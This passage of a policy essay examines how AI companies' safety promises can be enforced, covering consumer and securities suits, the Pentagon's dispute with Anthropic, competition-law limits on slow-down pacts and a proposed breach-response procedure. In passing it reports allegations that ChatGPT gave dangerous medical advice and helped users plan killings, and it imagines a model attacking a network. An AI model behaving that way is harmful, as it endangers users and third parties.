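California's suit also shows that a promise nobody could enforce directly can still lead to a penalty. Once a company uses the promise to win customers, the promise becomes a claim about a product, and consumer law forbids false claims. According to the privacy group EPIC (2026), Florida made a similar argument in June when it sued OpenAI and Altman for marketing ChatGPT as safe. The state alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings.

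The US Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The commission's chairman also helps lead the White House task force that negotiates with the same companies, which may make him slower to act against them. Britain's competition authority has had stronger powers since 2025 and can fine a company that misleads consumers up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €4 billion in the example above.

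Investors can also sue for their losses if a company selling shares misleads them about anything important to them. If a prospectus states that the company tests every model before staff use it, and the company knows it has skipped several, it could owe investors large damages. Companies include warnings in these documents to protect themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus mentions "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But in a 2021 case about Google's parent company, an American appeals court held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened.

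Neither route helps much with a vague promise, because courts tend to dismiss "we take safety seriously" as ordinary boasting.

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise binding. California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. The state got these terms because OpenAI needed its approval, so other governments should look for times when a company needs something from them, such as land, electricity or a large public contract. However, Bonta's November suit relies on consumer and nuisance law instead, possibly because a company can keep a promise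 to have a committee even if the committee misses the danger.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also abandon agreed terms. Anthropic's contract terms with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language, and the company refused.

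Hegseth could have just stopped buying Claude. Instead, on 3 March he formally determined that its use in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. The government also told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

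Two courts then ruled differently on separate parts of the dispute. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on purchasing security. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude in the Pentagon's systems as a security risk.

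On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The exclusion stands until the court rules otherwise. In September the department already expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

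The department had a reasonable interest in deciding how to use a tool it pays for, and it is awkward to depend on a supplier that can veto military uses. But other companies will have noticed what happened to one that kept its published limits. If a refusal can lead to a security designation, a company will be less willing to promise its customers or staff that it will refuse anything.

A contract can reduce this risk by listing the permitted uses and setting a procedure for changing them, with at least six months' notice if the parties cannot agree. Both sides can also promise that ending the contract will be the only consequence of such a disagreement. An official cannot sign away powers that Congress granted, so this promise would not have stopped Hegseth, but it would have given a court evidence about his motives.

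Companies have fewer remedies when a government breaks a voluntary agreement, for instance by leaking test results or failing to provide promised expertise. They can stop cooperating, which punishes the government but also weakens safety testing. An independent panel that hears complaints from both sides would be a better first step.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Competition law can hinder agreements between companies to be more careful, even when every company wants one, because customers lose out if rivals agree to hold back a better or cheaper product. The EU's main treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development".

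A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument and told the engineers to take it to Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because that agreement made products dirtier, but the case shows that authorities will examine pacts about technology as well as prices.

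Each AI company can still decide alone to pause, and companies can share test methods, warn each other about attacks, write open technical standards and lobby jointly for a law. The risk under competition law grows when they agree on launch dates or on a maximum level of capability, as OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence might require. Duball reports that, after the companies signed the White House accord, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said developers were "moving together as one", wording that few competition lawyers would have recommended.

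The safest way to avoid competition claims is a law that sets the limit itself, because the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. More narrowly, the US Defense Production Act lets officials approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The Justice Department can also state in writing that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but customers could still sue for three times their losses. In the EU, companies would have to show that an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A G7+ pact would need clearance in several of these systems, so governments should start seeking it before they ask companies to sign.

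### Promises that rivals do not share

Without such a pact, a company that delays a release to test for longer can lose customers to a rival that does not wait. In the first row of the table on fines, a month's delay costs €167 million in profit if customers switch. If every company waits, customers have no such rival to switch to, and the loss is much smaller. Each company may therefore prefer that all of them test for longer, yet still cut its own testing when it expects the others to cut theirs.

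Managers feel this pressure well before a launch. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing in the months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored staff concerns about security. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions.

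Some companies have written exceptions for competitive pressure into their commitments. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. A serious argument for this kind of clause is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, one of them may release the same dangerous model with less testing. But every company can make that argument about the others, and the careful ones may end up lowering their safeguards toward those of the least careful.

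To make the exception harder to abuse, an agreement should require a company using it to name the rival's model, publish its evidence 30 days before changing anything and let an AI institute comment. The institute may know from its own tests whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Drafters should also limit the exception to the promise that competition affects, since a rival's early launch is no reason to stop reporting incidents.

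### Writing the response into the agreement

The claimants in the American cases mostly want court orders. Besides the freeze on development that the non-profits seek, Florida asked a court on 28 September to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Courts may take years to decide, however, and by then the company will have replaced the models in question. An agreement can provide for a quicker response, as in this example:

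1. The AI institute sends the company a written notice of the breach. The company has 10 working days to reply and 30 days to fix the problem.
2. If it does not, the institute publishes the notice together with the company's reply.
3. After another 30 days, the government stops awarding the company new contracts and suspends its place in joint programmes. Existing public services continue.
4. If the company hid the breach or gave false information, the government may go straight to the third step and refer the case to a regulator.
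5. Either side may take a dispute to a panel of three people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two. The panel publishes its opinion within 14 days, leaving out secrets.

The time limits suit ordinary breaches. If a model is attacking someone's network, the agreement should require the company to stop the model immediately and raise any objections afterwards.

The third step is credible only if the government can manage without the company's next product. A ministry that has built its main service around one supplier will look for reasons not to suspend that supplier, and the supplier will know this. The Pentagon could act against Anthropic partly because other companies were ready to take over the work.
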